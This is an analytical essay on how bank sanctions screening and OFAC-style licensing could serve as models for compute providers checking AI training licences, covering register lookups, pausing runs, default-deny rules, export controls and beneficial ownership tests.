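When the UN lists someone, the authorities have to act before that person moves the money. Delay helps the listed person, and the public is harmed if the authorities act too late. When a new AI licence is delayed, the developer is harmed because it cannot start training. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 reserved chips standing idle cost $480,000 a day, so the developer will press the register's staff to hurry without prompting from FATF or anyone else.

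| Event | Who must act quickly | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| UN adds a name to a sanctions list | Governments, then banks | The public, since the person can move assets |
| UN removes a name | Governments, then banks | The person, whose assets stay frozen |
| Body grants an AI training licence | Register | The developer, whose chips stand idle |
| Body withdraws an AI training licence | Register, then every provider involved | The public, since training continues |

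When a licence is withdrawn, compute providers face the same problem as banks, because they may not hear about the change immediately. If the news took three days to reach a provider, as the UN's email did in November 2026, a developer running 10,000 H100s at full speed could perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the meantime, two and a half times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. If the provider's system checked the register every hour, the figure would fall to about 3.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

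Political deadlock would also affect a register of permissions in the opposite way from a sanctions list. While China held up Azhar's listing, the UN required nobody to freeze his money. If the members of a licensing body could not agree, developers would get no new licences and training above the threshold would stop. This is safer if the main worry is a dangerous model, but it lets every member with a veto hold back its rivals' companies. MIRI's proposed council would give both the United States and China this power, because they would initially have to agree unanimously. A government whose leading developers had waited months for a decision might well tell its providers to stop consulting the register.

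## How a bank screens customers and payments

When OFAC or the UN lists someone, a bank has to find that person among what may be millions of customers and in the payments it processes. *Sanctions Screening Guidance*, from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of 13 large international banks, describes screening as comparing one string of text with another to detect similarities. The bank loads the list, tidies the names, compares them with its own records and scores each pair. If a score is high enough, the software raises an alert and holds the payment or flags the account. An employee then decides whether the two names belong to the same person, and the bank releases, blocks or rejects the payment.

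American sanctions law bans certain transactions but does not require banks to screen for them. OFAC describes screening as something US persons "may choose" to use. New York is stricter with the banks it supervises. Part 504 of its financial regulations, reproduced by the legal website Justia, requires a "filtering program", manual or automated, that is reasonably designed to stop transactions prohibited by OFAC. The bank must test the program before and after installing it, document how it works, fund it properly and keep checking that its settings suit the bank's risks. Each year the board or a senior officer must confirm that the bank complies, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains.

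### Loading the list and cleaning the names

Most large banks buy sanctions lists from vendors, who merge the official lists into one format and add foreign spellings. This saves work but adds a step at which names can arrive late or go missing. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has assessed more than 150 firms since February 2022. Its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the firms the FCA examined said they loaded updates within a day of notification.

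Banks do not screen for everything on the list. The Wolfsberg Group does not expect them to screen for weak aliases, such as nicknames and common acronyms, because these produce many alerts and rarely help to confirm a match. Many banks would probably leave out the "low quality" alias in the Bahamian notice.

Cleaning removes differences that have nothing to do with identity. The software converts text to lowercase, strips punctuation and replaces abbreviations, so that "Havin Bank Ltd." and "HAVIN BANK LIMITED" become the same text. Simple rules also introduce mistakes, since "St." may stand for "street" or "saint". The FCA found systems that excluded one-word names by default, and others in which a title such as "Dr" lowered the match score enough to prevent an alert. Some long names exceeded a character limit and failed to produce an alert. In several cases the bank had to ask its vendor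 why the system behaved this way.

### Customers and payments

Banks screen customers when they open an account and again whenever the sanctions list or the customer's details change. Many compare their whole customer base with the list every day, as did about three-quarters of the firms that the FCA examined.

A bank has verified its own customer's identity, but it usually doesn't know the other party to a payment and may have only a name and an address. It therefore has to check payments separately, before the money leaves. The Wolfsberg Group describes real-time screening of cross-border payments as common practice, but considers it less useful for domestic payments, where the other bank has already screened its customer under the same law.

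The two checks can fail together if the list changes while money is in transit. In one of the FCA's cases, a bank screened a payment and sent it on, and the payment came back shortly after the original sender had come under sanctions. The bank did not screen it again, so the sender got back money that the bank should have frozen.

### Two spellings of one name

An exact comparison finds only names spelled identically, and most Russian, Arabic and Chinese names have several spellings in the Roman alphabet. Banks therefore use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are. One common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other.

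Suppose the list contains an invented man, Yevgeny Sokolov, and a payment order calls him Evgenii Sokolov. Deleting the first letter of "yevgeny" gives "evgeny", changing the final "y" to "i" gives "evgeni", and adding another "i" gives "evgenii". The surname stays the same, so the edit distance is 3. Each full name has 15 characters, including the space, and a simple score out of 100 is:

100 × (1 − 3/15) = 80

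Suppose another payment names Yevgeny Sobolev, who has nothing to do with the listed man. Changing "k" to "b" and "o" to "e" turns "sokolov" into "sobolev", so the edit distance is 2 and the score is about 87. The table shows what happens if the bank raises an alert for every score at or above its threshold.

| Threshold | Evgenii Sokolov, the listed man (80) | Yevgeny Sobolev, a different man (87) |
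|---|---|---|
| 80 | Correct alert | False alert |
| 85 | Missed | False alert |
| 90 | Missed | No alert |

At a threshold of 85, the bank stops the payment from Sobolev, who isn't listed, and misses the one from Sokolov, who is. With this measure alone, any threshold low enough to catch Sokolov also stops Sobolev. Banks therefore combine several measures. Jaro-Winkler gives extra weight to matching letters at the start of a name, and Soundex compares how names sound. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* uses both and lets the user adjust the threshold with a slider.

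OFAC (2014) declined to recommend a threshold because the facts of each search differ, so two banks can check the same payment against the same list and get different results. A bank's own results can also change after a software update. OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021) advised users to repeat their tests after OFAC added another algorithm to the tool.

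### Why almost every alert is false

Even an accurate system produces mostly false alerts, because very few payments involve listed people. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 10 involve someone on the list. Its system detects 95 percent of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. Reviewers then receive 9 or 10 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones (0.5 percent of 999,990), so about one alert in 530 is true.

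If each alert takes five minutes, the reviewers spend about 417 hours on them. Lowering the threshold would catch more listed people but also produce more false alerts. If it raised detection from 95 to 99 percent and doubled the false alerts, the bank would review another 5,000 payments to catch, on average, 0.4 more true matches.

The reviewer looks for details that distinguish the customer from the listed person. In guidance updated in September 2026, OFAC tells organisations to check first which list produced the alert, since screening software often includes lists other than OFAC's, such as the FBI's Most Wanted list. They should then compare the full entry, including date of birth, nationality and passport number, with what they know about the customer, and ask for documents if necessary. Before the update, OFAC told staff who found several similarities to telephone it. It now states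 that it does not confirm matches, which leaves the decision with the bank.

A bank can put people it has cleared on what OFAC calls a "false hit list", so that they do not keep setting off the same alert. This is sensible as long as the bank checks them again when the sanctions list changes.

Reviewers also work under time pressure. Around 44 percent of firms told the FCA that they resolved name alerts within one working day on average, while more than a quarter took three to five days. At one bank, analysts trying to meet internal targets skipped a mandatory step and missed the link between salary payments and a listed person's ships. Even without targets, reviewers have little incentive to read each alert carefully, because in the example above a reviewer who cleared every alert unread would be right 99.8 percent of the time.

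### How well the systems work

The FCA tests screening systems with a synthetic data set that firms load into them, according to UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. When a name matched the sanctions list exactly, 90 percent of the alerts correctly identified the listed party. When the spelling differed slightly, the figure fell to 75 percent. The systems therefore have trouble even with exact matches, which ought to be easy. The FCA reports both results as shares of the alerts raised, so they don't show how many listed names produced no alert.

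Real matches are too rare to show whether a system works. The same review reports that 95 percent of the firms screening customers had found no true match among those customers since 2022, and 98 percent had found none among payments. Most of these firms probably had no sanctioned customers, but a broken system would also have found no matches.

Starling is a British app-based bank that had about 3.6 million customers in 2023. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to the bank reports that, for more than five years from July 2017, its screening system compared individual customers only with listed people who had British citizenship or residence, who were 39 of the 3,088 people on the British sanctions list. Between July 2022 and January 2023 the system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers. The bank did not track the number of alerts, so nobody noticed until an internal review in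 January 2023. At least one listed person had opened an account.

Starling also compared its customers with the list only every 14 days, a practice it had kept from when it was smaller, and it screened payments with a tool designed for screening customers. It had no record of ever testing the system. The FCA fined it £28.96 million, partly for these failures and partly for opening accounts for 49,183 high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

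The repairs give a rare view of real alert volumes. When Starling screened its 3.5 million active customers again in February 2023, it got about 48,000 alerts, or 1.4 for every 100 customers. Its review of 3,988,143 past payments, many of them international, produced 795,712 alerts, or about one for every five payments, which is 40 times the rate in the worked example. The payment review took 16 months and found potential breaches, which the bank reported.

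Language models may reduce the number of false alerts. In a US Federal Reserve study, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) paired each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists with an identical copy, a variant that should match, a similar text that should not, and an unrelated text. Eight language models scored each of the 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100. Averaged over match thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy matching method and detected 11 percent more true matches. The four smaller models produced 80 percent fewer false positives, with the same gain in detection.

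Fuzzy methods did badly on the hard pairs because they gave similar scores to true and false matches, as edit distance did with Sokolov and Sobolev. But Allen and Hatfield left out personal names and took their examples from ten countries that use the Roman alphabet, which avoids most of the transliteration problem. They also compared prepared pairs instead of searching a whole list. If the 92 percent reduction did hold in the worked example, reviewers would see about 400 false alerts instead of 5,000, still more than 40 for each true one.

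Speed was the main drawback. The larger models took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons that took the fuzzy methods seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried using fuzzy scores for the clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to a language model. This cut the time by 45 percent without losing accuracy. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better, but a bank would still want to settle easy cases with a faster method.

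### What happens after a true match

Once reviewers confirm a match, the bank checks whether an exemption or an OFAC licence allows the transaction. If neither does, the bank must block any payment in which a blocked person has an interest, such as a payment to someone on the SDN list. OFAC gives the example of putting blocked funds in a separate, interest-bearing account at a federally insured American institution that allows only debits authorised by OFAC. The bank must reject a payment that would break the sanctions on a country but involves no blocked person.

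Marking an account as frozen may not stop every payment. The FCA describes a bank whose staff marked a customer's account as frozen but did not cancel the products attached to it, so a debit card payment and an internal transfer still went through.

The bank's report to OFAC, due within ten business days, must include copies of the payment instructions or other documents. The bank must also report all property that was blocked as of 30 June by 30 September each year. These duties extend beyond banks. Under OFAC's *Reports on rejected transactions*, any US person who rejects a transaction because it would break sanctions must report it, so American compute providers already have this duty.

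Frozen money can stay frozen for years. The owner may obtain a licence for a particular payment, or OFAC may remove the owner from the list, in which case the bank can release the money without a licence. If a bank froze an account by mistake, for example because the customer shares a listed person's name, OFAC lets it release the money and file a report. The bank risks a penalty if a blocked person does have an interest in the money it releases. Reports on unblocking are also due within ten business days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

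Banks must keep the records for ten years. The period was five years until March 2025, when OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) extended it to match the longer time Congress had given the government to bring sanctions cases. One commenter objected that EU law requires banks to delete some of the same records after five years. OFAC acknowledged the tension but left the rule unchanged.

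### Looking up a licence number

Compute providers would need less of this machinery to check AI training licences. American providers would still have to compare their customers with the SDN list, which requires fuzzy matching and people to review the alerts. But a licence has a number, so finding it in the register would require only an exact lookup. The developer would give the provider the number, and the register would return the holder's name, the permitted amount of computation, the approved sites and the expiry date. The provider would then compare these with the order.

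According to the Wolfsberg Group, amounts, dates and transaction reference numbers are irrelevant to sanctions screening. In a licence check they would matter most, because a genuine licence might cover less compute than the training run needs or might have expired.

Errors would also be less dangerous in licence checks. A misspelled name can let a sanctioned person slip past a bank's screening, and that person has no reason to correct it. If a developer mistypes a licence number, the provider refuses the order and the developer will soon supply the right one. Providers can therefore require an exact match, which leaves no threshold to set and avoids anything like the 5,000 false alerts. False alerts about rare events become a problem again only if providers try to infer unlicensed training from patterns of chip use.

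Looking up a licence number cannot establish that the company presenting it is the rightful holder or that the licence covers the job. These questions need judgement, and a provider with few customers at this scale has time for that. The Wolfsberg Group accepts manual screening when a bank has only a small set of names to check, and Part 504 allows a manual program. Suppose a provider has 40 customers training models above the licensing threshold. In the 417 hours that the bank's reviewers spend on one million payments, the provider's staff could spend more than ten hours on each customer. They could also phone the licensing body, which would know every licence holder and could give a definite answer, something OFAC no longer offers banks.

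This advantage depends on a high threshold. Under MIRI's draft treaty, using 16 H100s for a week would be enough to require approval, and a large cloud company might have thousands of customers who do that. The company could still look up every number automatically, but its staff could no longer examine each customer closely.

A failure like Starling's would still be possible. A provider's system might check an outdated copy of the register, or accept any number in the right format, and nobody would notice if unlicensed customers were rare. A regulator could copy the FCA's method and supply test numbers for licences that had expired, been withdrawn or belonged to someone else. A few dozen numbers would cover most cases, far fewer than a test of name screening needs, because names can be misspelled in so many ways.

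### Pausing a run instead of freezing money

If a developer has no licence when it asks to start a training run, the provider can refuse the job. This resembles rejecting a payment, since the developer keeps its money, code and data. The closest equivalent of blocking a payment is pausing a run already under way, for example because the licence has been suspended or its holder is in doubt.

Developers routinely save the state of a training run because chips fail. The saved copy, called a checkpoint, contains the model's parameters and the other numbers needed to continue. If the provider stops the run an hour after the last checkpoint, the developer loses an hour's work, worth $20,000 for 10,000 chips at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. With a few minutes' warning, the developer could save a new checkpoint, lose almost nothing, and resume from the same point weeks later.

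The cost comes from the delay. If a bank freezes $10 million for 30 days at an assumed interest rate of 4 percent, the account earns about $33,000. If a provider pauses a run on 10,000 reserved chips for 30 days, the idle chips cost $14.4 million. A review of three to five days, which many banks need for a name alert, would cost between $1.4 million and $2.4 million. The provider could rent the chips to someone else during the review, but the developer might then wait a long time for 10,000 chips to become free at once. Providers would therefore need a quick way to correct mistakes. OFAC's rule for mistaken identity is a good model because it lets the bank release the property first and report afterwards.

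Pausing a training run also protects the public less than freezing an account does, because a checkpoint can be copied. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters might be about 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit connection can transfer in under 20 minutes. The FCA lists moving money out of an account shortly after a sanctions listing as a common risk, and a developer who expected a pause could move a half-trained model out in the same way. The provider would have to stop outgoing transfers before it stopped the chips. It would also have to close every route to the stored files, which the bank that left the debit card working failed to do with its customer's money.

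Even then, the developer might already keep copies with another company and could resume there if that company did not check the licence. A report due within ten business days would come too late to warn other providers, since a run on 10,000 H100s could pass the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in little more than a day. The first provider would have to notify the register at once, so the next provider to look up the licence would find it suspended.

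## Refusing the listed and admitting only the licensed

If a bank's software finds no match on the sanctions list, the payment goes ahead. The sender does not have to prove anything and usually never learns that the bank checked. A compute provider checking AI training licences would instead refuse every training run above the size threshold unless the customer had a valid licence, an arrangement known as default-deny. This would move the burden of proof from the state, which has to identify a dangerous person before banks can refuse that person, to the developer, who would have to satisfy a licensing body before any provider could accept its run.

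### How each rule goes wrong

Suppose a provider has 100 customers whose training runs are large enough to need a licence, and 5 of them don't have one. The government knows about 3 of the 5 and puts them on a blacklist. Even if the provider matches every name on the list, the other 2 still get their chips, and each missed match adds to that number. A licence check stops all 5, as long as none of them has a forged or borrowed licence. But if the provider wrongly rejects 1 percent of the 95 licensed customers, perhaps because its copy of the register is out of date, it also turns away about one lawful customer.

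A lawful customer who is wrongly refused, for example because of a mistyped licence number, will soon get the mistake corrected, whereas a blacklist's errors may last until an investigator happens to find them.

Licence checks look worse as the threshold falls. If a lower threshold covered 1,000 customers, with 5 still unlicensed, the same 1 percent error rate would stop about 10 lawful customers, and the check would still catch only 2 more unlicensed customers than the blacklist. At a bank like Starling, with 3.6 million customers, that error rate would shut out 36,000 people. Default-deny is therefore tolerable for a small number of very large customers but would be a poor rule for ordinary banking.

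### Payments that need permission

Banks nevertheless apply default-deny to part of their business. American sanctions forbid nearly all dealings with Iran, so a bank must refuse a payment connected with Iran unless an exemption or an OFAC licence covers it. A general licence covers a class of transactions, and anyone who meets its terms can use it without applying. To get a specific licence, a party must apply and name everyone with an interest in the transaction. Under the licensing regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, OFAC's policy is not to grant a specific licence for something that a general licence already allows, which keeps routine transactions out of its queue.

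According to FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, a chapter of the manual for American bank examiners, a bank should verify that a payment meets the criteria of a general licence before processing it under that licence. If a customer claims to have a specific licence, the bank should check the payment against the licence's terms and dates, and may want to keep a copy of the licence.

OFAC's *General License GG* (2026) gave companies from 21 October to 20 November to wind down their business with Karnakis and Karnakis. Suppose an American company asks its bank on 10 November to pay the firm's last invoice. The bank must establish that the payment is part of winding down existing business, that the payee is Karnakis and Karnakis or a company in which it owns at least 50 percent, and that no other blocked person is involved. It must also put the money into a blocked account. The bank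 would have to refuse a payment for a new order, because that would not be part of winding down. It would also have to refuse to pay the old invoice on 21 November, because the licence would have expired.

Software can check a payment's date, but an employee has to decide whether the payment is "ordinarily incident and necessary" to winding down a business. An AI training licence could avoid most such questions by stating its scope in numbers, such as a maximum total of FLOP.

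For certain general licences, mostly covering humanitarian work and official business, OFAC lets a bank rely on the information it has in the ordinary course of business to assess a customer's claim that a payment is licensed. The exception is when the bank knows or has reason to know that the payment falls outside the licence. Guidance on the website of NIGC, the federal regulator of casinos on tribal land, recommends that a bank also obtain a statement from the licence holder that the transaction complies. The bank should keep a copy of the licence in case another bank in the payment chain asks for proof.

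OFAC can also amend or revoke any licence at any time, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. On 24 August 2026, it suspended five general licences for Iran, including those for personal remittances and academic exchanges. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) gave people until 8 September to wind down what they had already started. A bank that checked a family's monthly transfer in July and then let it repeat automatically would have been breaking the law by October. Users who fail to file a required report on time may also lose the permission a general licence gives them.

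A licence also does not oblige a bank to process the payment it allows. In *My U.S. bank refused to process a requested payment related to energy* (2022), OFAC advises customers whose bank refuses a payment allowed by a general licence to talk to the bank or call OFAC's hotline. A compute provider could likewise refuse the holder of an AI training licence. Some of the largest providers train their own models, so they might have a commercial reason to turn away a licensed rival. A licensing law could at least require providers to give the developer and the regulator a reason for refusing.

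### Money transmitters and cannabis shops

Banks also check licences that other authorities have issued. A money transmitter sends its customers' money to other people, often abroad. In the United States it must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and nearly every state requires its own licence. It also needs a bank account. In 2005 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators told banks to confirm a transmitter's identity, its registration, its state licences and whether it was acting as another company's agent. A bank that discovered an unlicensed transmitter was supposed to report it, but could decide whether to close the account. The regulators said they did not expect banks to supervise the industry for them.

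Registration proves much less than a licence. A money transmitter registers by filing a form, and FinCEN warns that inclusion on its public list is not an endorsement. State regulators usually examine a company's owners and finances before licensing it. An AI register would likewise need to distinguish developers who have received approval for a training run from those who have only notified a regulator of one.

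Several states had legalised the cannabis trade by 2014, but it remained a federal crime, so a bank that accepted the proceeds risked a money laundering case. In February of that year, FinCEN advised banks taking on cannabis companies to confirm each company's licence with the state, review its licence application and ask the state for any other information it had about the company. Banks also had to file suspicious activity reports on these customers, even when they appeared to be following state law.

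Most banks declined cannabis customers. In late 2019, a little over 700 of more than 10,000 American banks and credit unions were reporting such customers to FinCEN. A state licence showed that a customer was legal under state law but did not protect the bank from federal prosecution. Many banks also turned away money transmitters, which were legal everywhere. In November 2014, FinCEN said publicly that banks were closing transmitters' accounts without assessing each company's risk. These accounts bring in little money compared with the cost of monitoring them and the penalty for a mistake, so refusing the whole sector can be a sensible business decision.

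Compute providers have more reason to keep large developers, who may spend millions of dollars on a single run. They are more likely to turn away small developers just above the threshold, whose fees may not cover the cost of checking them. It would help if the law excused providers from penalties when they had consulted the register and had no reason to doubt the licence, much as OFAC lets banks rely on ordinary business information.

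### Approved data centers and chip designers

American export controls have also relied on advance approval. In October 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End User programme. It covered data centers in countries where advanced chips needed an export licence, except countries under an American arms embargo. Once BIS had approved an operator, exporters could ship chips to its named sites without applying for a licence each time.

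In its Federal Register notice (2024), BIS said it expected only ten applications. It asked applicants for a list of current and potential customers, the amount of compute each use would need, and details of any business with companies on the Entity List or the SDN list. The host country's government also had to give assurances. BIS could set conditions, such as a limit on the computing power available to countries of concern, and could suspend or revoke its approval. Operators had to report their customers and the use of their chips every six months and allow American officials to inspect the site.

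The exporter had little to work out for itself. It looked for the operator on a published list and obtained a certificate from the operator before the first shipment. Checking an AI licence would be equally simple for a compute provider if the licensing body had already investigated the developer.

BIS adopted a second approval system, for chip designers, after blacklisting had not worked well enough. Many designers send their plans to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. In October 2023, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the bureau added 13 Chinese companies involved in AI chips to the Entity List and gave foundries a set of warning signs. One sign was an order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But some chips with fewer transistors were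 also fast enough to need a licence, and customers could misstate a chip's performance. They could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful.

The best-known failure involved Huawei, which was on the Entity List. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that TSMC made chips for another Chinese company, Sophgo, and the chips turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B AI accelerators. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote that Huawei obtained millions of the chips this way. Screening for Huawei's name could not have prevented this, because the order was in Sophgo's name.

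Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that an advanced chip needs a licence unless the foundry can show otherwise. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains that the presumption covers logic chips made with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process. At first, a foundry could overcome the presumption if the chip's designer was one of 33 companies BIS had approved, including Nvidia and Apple, or an "authorised" designer from Taiwan or one of a group of friendly countries, provided that the foundry sent BIS quarterly reports on its orders. For smaller chips, with a standard limit of 30 billion transistors, the foundry or one of 24 approved packaging companies could instead verify the transistor count.

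Authorised status was partly an interim permission for designers awaiting full approval. From 13 April 2026 a designer also had to apply for full approval, and it would lose its authorised status 180 days after applying. An AI licensing body could similarly grant provisional permission so that a backlog of applications does not hold up developers. But a fixed limit would hurt developers if the regulator missed its deadline, so the permission should probably last until the regulator decides.

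It was unclear at first whether foundries had to follow the rule. In a letter that Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026, Moolenaar blamed this on BIS's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce some of the Biden administration's chip controls. BIS tightened the rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that the remaining options now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the South Korean trade paper Electronic Times, that BIS withdrew both transistor-count options for designers linked to countries of concern, such as China and Russia, or to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers now have to be approved or authorised. BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia and splitting designs into chips below the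 limit.

The change also affects honest designers. Small companies had relied on the transistor counts because they lacked approval. A start-up based in Malaysia would not meet the 2025 test for authorised status, so it must either win full approval or find a foundry willing to apply for a licence.

### Deciding that a run needs a licence

A bank can usually tell from the countries and names in a payment order whether the payment needs OFAC's permission. A training run needs a licence only above a certain size, so someone has to determine whether it exceeds that size. Developers could declare the size, but those without a licence would have a reason to understate it. The licensing body sees only what others report to it. This leaves the provider, which can see the size of a compute order but may not know its purpose.

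Foundries had a similar problem with chip performance. BIS responded by basing its presumption on the manufacturing process, which a foundry can verify immediately, rather than on what the designer says about the chip. A compute provider could likewise presume that an order needs a training licence if the chips could exceed the threshold during the rental period. At an assumed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the presumption would cover an order for 5,000 H100s for 30 days, because at full speed they could perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

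A customer who wanted those chips only to run a finished chatbot would then need an exemption. Otherwise, every large chatbot service would need a licence for training that it never does. The licensing body could issue something like an OFAC general licence for inference, which customers could use after declaring that they would not train a model. The withdrawal of the transistor-count options suggests that evaders would soon try to use this exemption, so the provider would still need to check what the job was doing (how to measure that is a separate problem).

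### Licensing the run or the developer

The authorities could license each run separately or license the developer for all its runs. Instead of issuing licences, they could keep a blacklist of developers they had refused or banned. The table continues the example of 100 customers, 95 of them lawful, and assumes that each lawful customer does five large runs a year.

| Design | Applications a year from lawful customers | Unlicensed customers let through | Lawful business wrongly stopped at a 1 percent error rate |
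|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for each run | 475 | 0 | About 5 runs |
| Licence for each developer, renewed yearly | 95 | 0 | About 1 customer |
| Blacklist alone | 0 | 2 | None, apart from mistaken name matches |

A licence for each run gives the authorities the most control. They can examine the planned model and its safety measures, then cap the run's compute and set its site and end date. A borrowed licence would be of limited use because it would cover only one job. But if each application took a reviewer three weeks, 475 run applications would occupy about 31 people for a year, compared with about 6 for the 95 developer licences. Developers also change their plans when a run goes badly or unexpectedly well, and each change could require a licence amendment. Developers would also have to reveal confidential plans to the licensing body before every large run.

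A developer licence suits companies that train often. The licensing body examines the company's security and safety procedures once a year, and the provider then has only one licence to check. However, a trustworthy company can still train a dangerous model, and the provider would have no reason to stop it. The licence is also worth more to an impostor or to a related company that wants to borrow it. Established companies may benefit most, judging from BIS's first list of approved chip designers, which was mostly large corporations. Revoking the licence would stop all of a developer's large runs at once, so a regulator might hesitate to do it.

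Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers could refuse to deploy an unlicensed model. This would not prevent the training, but it could catch a developer who had trained the model with a provider that did not check for a licence.

OFAC's combination of general and specific licences is a reasonable compromise. Approved developers could carry out ordinary large runs under a general licence, notifying the licensing body of each one. They would need a specific licence only for the largest or most unusual runs. Reviewers would then spend most of their time on the runs that most worry the authorities.

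The argument for using only a blacklist is that the 95 lawful customers should not have to apply for licences just so that the provider can stop 2 more. If each application cost $200,000 in staff and legal fees, one developer licence each would cost $19 million a year in total. With a blacklist, the provider could check a short list of names in moments, and an outage in the register would not delay anyone's work. The government might already know most of the organisations able to train the largest models, and if so, it could list the dangerous ones directly.

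This objection is stronger for smaller runs. A $200,000 application would add about 1.4 percent to the $14.4 million cost of renting 10,000 chips for 30 days. At the same hourly price, the 16 H100s that would trigger approval under MIRI's draft treaty cost only about $5,400 for a week, so the application would cost 37 times as much as the computing. For runs that small, a blacklist is the better choice unless applications are very cheap.

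For the largest runs, however, a developer can evade a blacklist as Huawei did, by ordering through a company that nobody has listed yet. Used alone, a list of refused applicants would also give developers a reason not to apply, since only companies that had applied and been refused would be barred from renting chips.

A blacklist would be more useful as an addition to licences. A licence check does not stop a banned developer from renting chips for many jobs below the threshold, but a blacklist could. It could also name the people who ran a banned company, so that providers would recognise them if they returned with a new one. The list should be limited to developers who have lost a licence through misconduct, because an honest applicant may be refused for lack of documents or adequate security. OFAC lets unsuccessful applicants reapply. BIS stated in both of its approval programmes that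 a failed request would not create a new licence requirement or prevent the company from obtaining ordinary export licences.

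## Finding who is behind a customer

A sanctioned person can set up a new company within days, and its name will not be on any list. Sanctions law therefore extends a freeze from listed people to the companies they own, so a bank has to know who owns its customers. The records it relies on are often poor. Compute providers would have to use the same records and also decide which of several companies behind a training run needs the licence.

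### The 50 Percent Rule

Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property* (2014), a company is blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. For example, a company is blocked if two blocked persons own 25 percent each. American banks must freeze a blocked company's assets even if it is not on the SDN list.

The test for indirect ownership applies to one company at a time. Suppose a blocked person owns 50 percent of company A, which owns 50 percent of company B. A is blocked, so its entire stake in B counts, and B is blocked too, even though the person's economic share of B is only 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5).

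Now suppose the person owns 25 percent of A and 25 percent of another company, C, and that A and C each own half of B. The person's economic share of B is again 25 percent, but B is not blocked, because neither A nor C is blocked. A bank that only multiplied the percentages would get 25 percent in both examples and could not tell in which one B was blocked. Both examples come from OFAC's published FAQs.

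A company is not automatically blocked just because a blocked person controls it, for example by owning 10 percent of it and choosing its directors. OFAC still advises caution, since it may list such a company later. Americans also may not use the company to deal with the blocked person indirectly. For example, they may not enter into a contract that a blocked chief executive has signed.

### Control in Europe

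The European Union and Britain consider control as well as ownership. In guidance from July 2024, the Council of the EU sets the ownership threshold at 50 percent or more and adds up the shares of different listed people. It also gives criteria for control, such as the power to appoint most of the board or the right to use the company's assets. Meeting one criterion is enough, unless someone can show that the listed person does not in fact have control.

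Britain requires a stake of more than 50 percent and does not usually add different people's shares together, according to *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026), by OFAC and its British counterpart, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI). But Britain's control test is very broad, covering a company if it is reasonable to expect that a listed person could get their way in its affairs if they chose to. Evidence that the person has never used this power does not prove that they lack it, according to OFSI's *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026).

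| Structure | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two listed people own 25 percent each | Blocked | Frozen, in principle | Not frozen, unless they act jointly or one has control |
| A listed person owns 50 percent of A, which owns 50 percent of B | Both blocked | A frozen, and probably B | Neither frozen on ownership alone |
| A listed person owns 10 percent and can appoint most of the board | Not automatically blocked | Frozen, unless someone disproves control | Frozen |

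A control test is harder to evade but also harder to apply. In 2023 the English Court of Appeal remarked that, on a literal reading, President Putin might control every company in Russia. The British government replied that it did not presume this. OFSI received 42 responses to its call for evidence. OFSI's *Ownership and control* reports that the difficult cases mostly involved Russia, state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts. It also reports that firms spent more on legal advice and senior staff's time when they had little information. OFSI is considering whether to adopt the American and EU approach of adding up shares and counting a stake of exactly 50 percent.

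### Owners below 25 percent

American banks collect most of their ownership information under a separate KYC rule from 2016. When a company opens an account, the bank must identify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of it, and one person who manages or controls it. This ownership threshold is different from the 50 percent threshold used to determine whether the company is blocked.

Because the two thresholds differ, a company can be blocked without the bank having to identify the owners responsible. If three blocked persons own 20 percent each, their combined 60 percent means the company is blocked, but none of them owns enough for the bank to have to ask for their names. Long ownership chains cause the same problem. If a blocked person owns half of A, which owns half of B, which owns half of C, that person's economic share in C is only 12.5 percent, yet C is blocked.

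Edgevana's form for chip buyers uses the same 25 percent threshold, but a provider renting 10,000 chips to one customer could easily ask for the name of every owner with more than 5 percent.

### Where the facts come from

A bank may generally rely on what a company tells it about the company's owners, unless the bank knows of something that casts doubt on the answer. In February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify and verify a company's owners each time the company opens another account.

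The United States tried to build a register that banks could check these answers against. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to give FinCEN the names, birth dates, addresses and identity documents of anyone who owned 25 percent or more, according to Compliance Week's *Texas court halts FinCEN beneficial ownership reporting requirements*. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (March 2025) exempted American companies.

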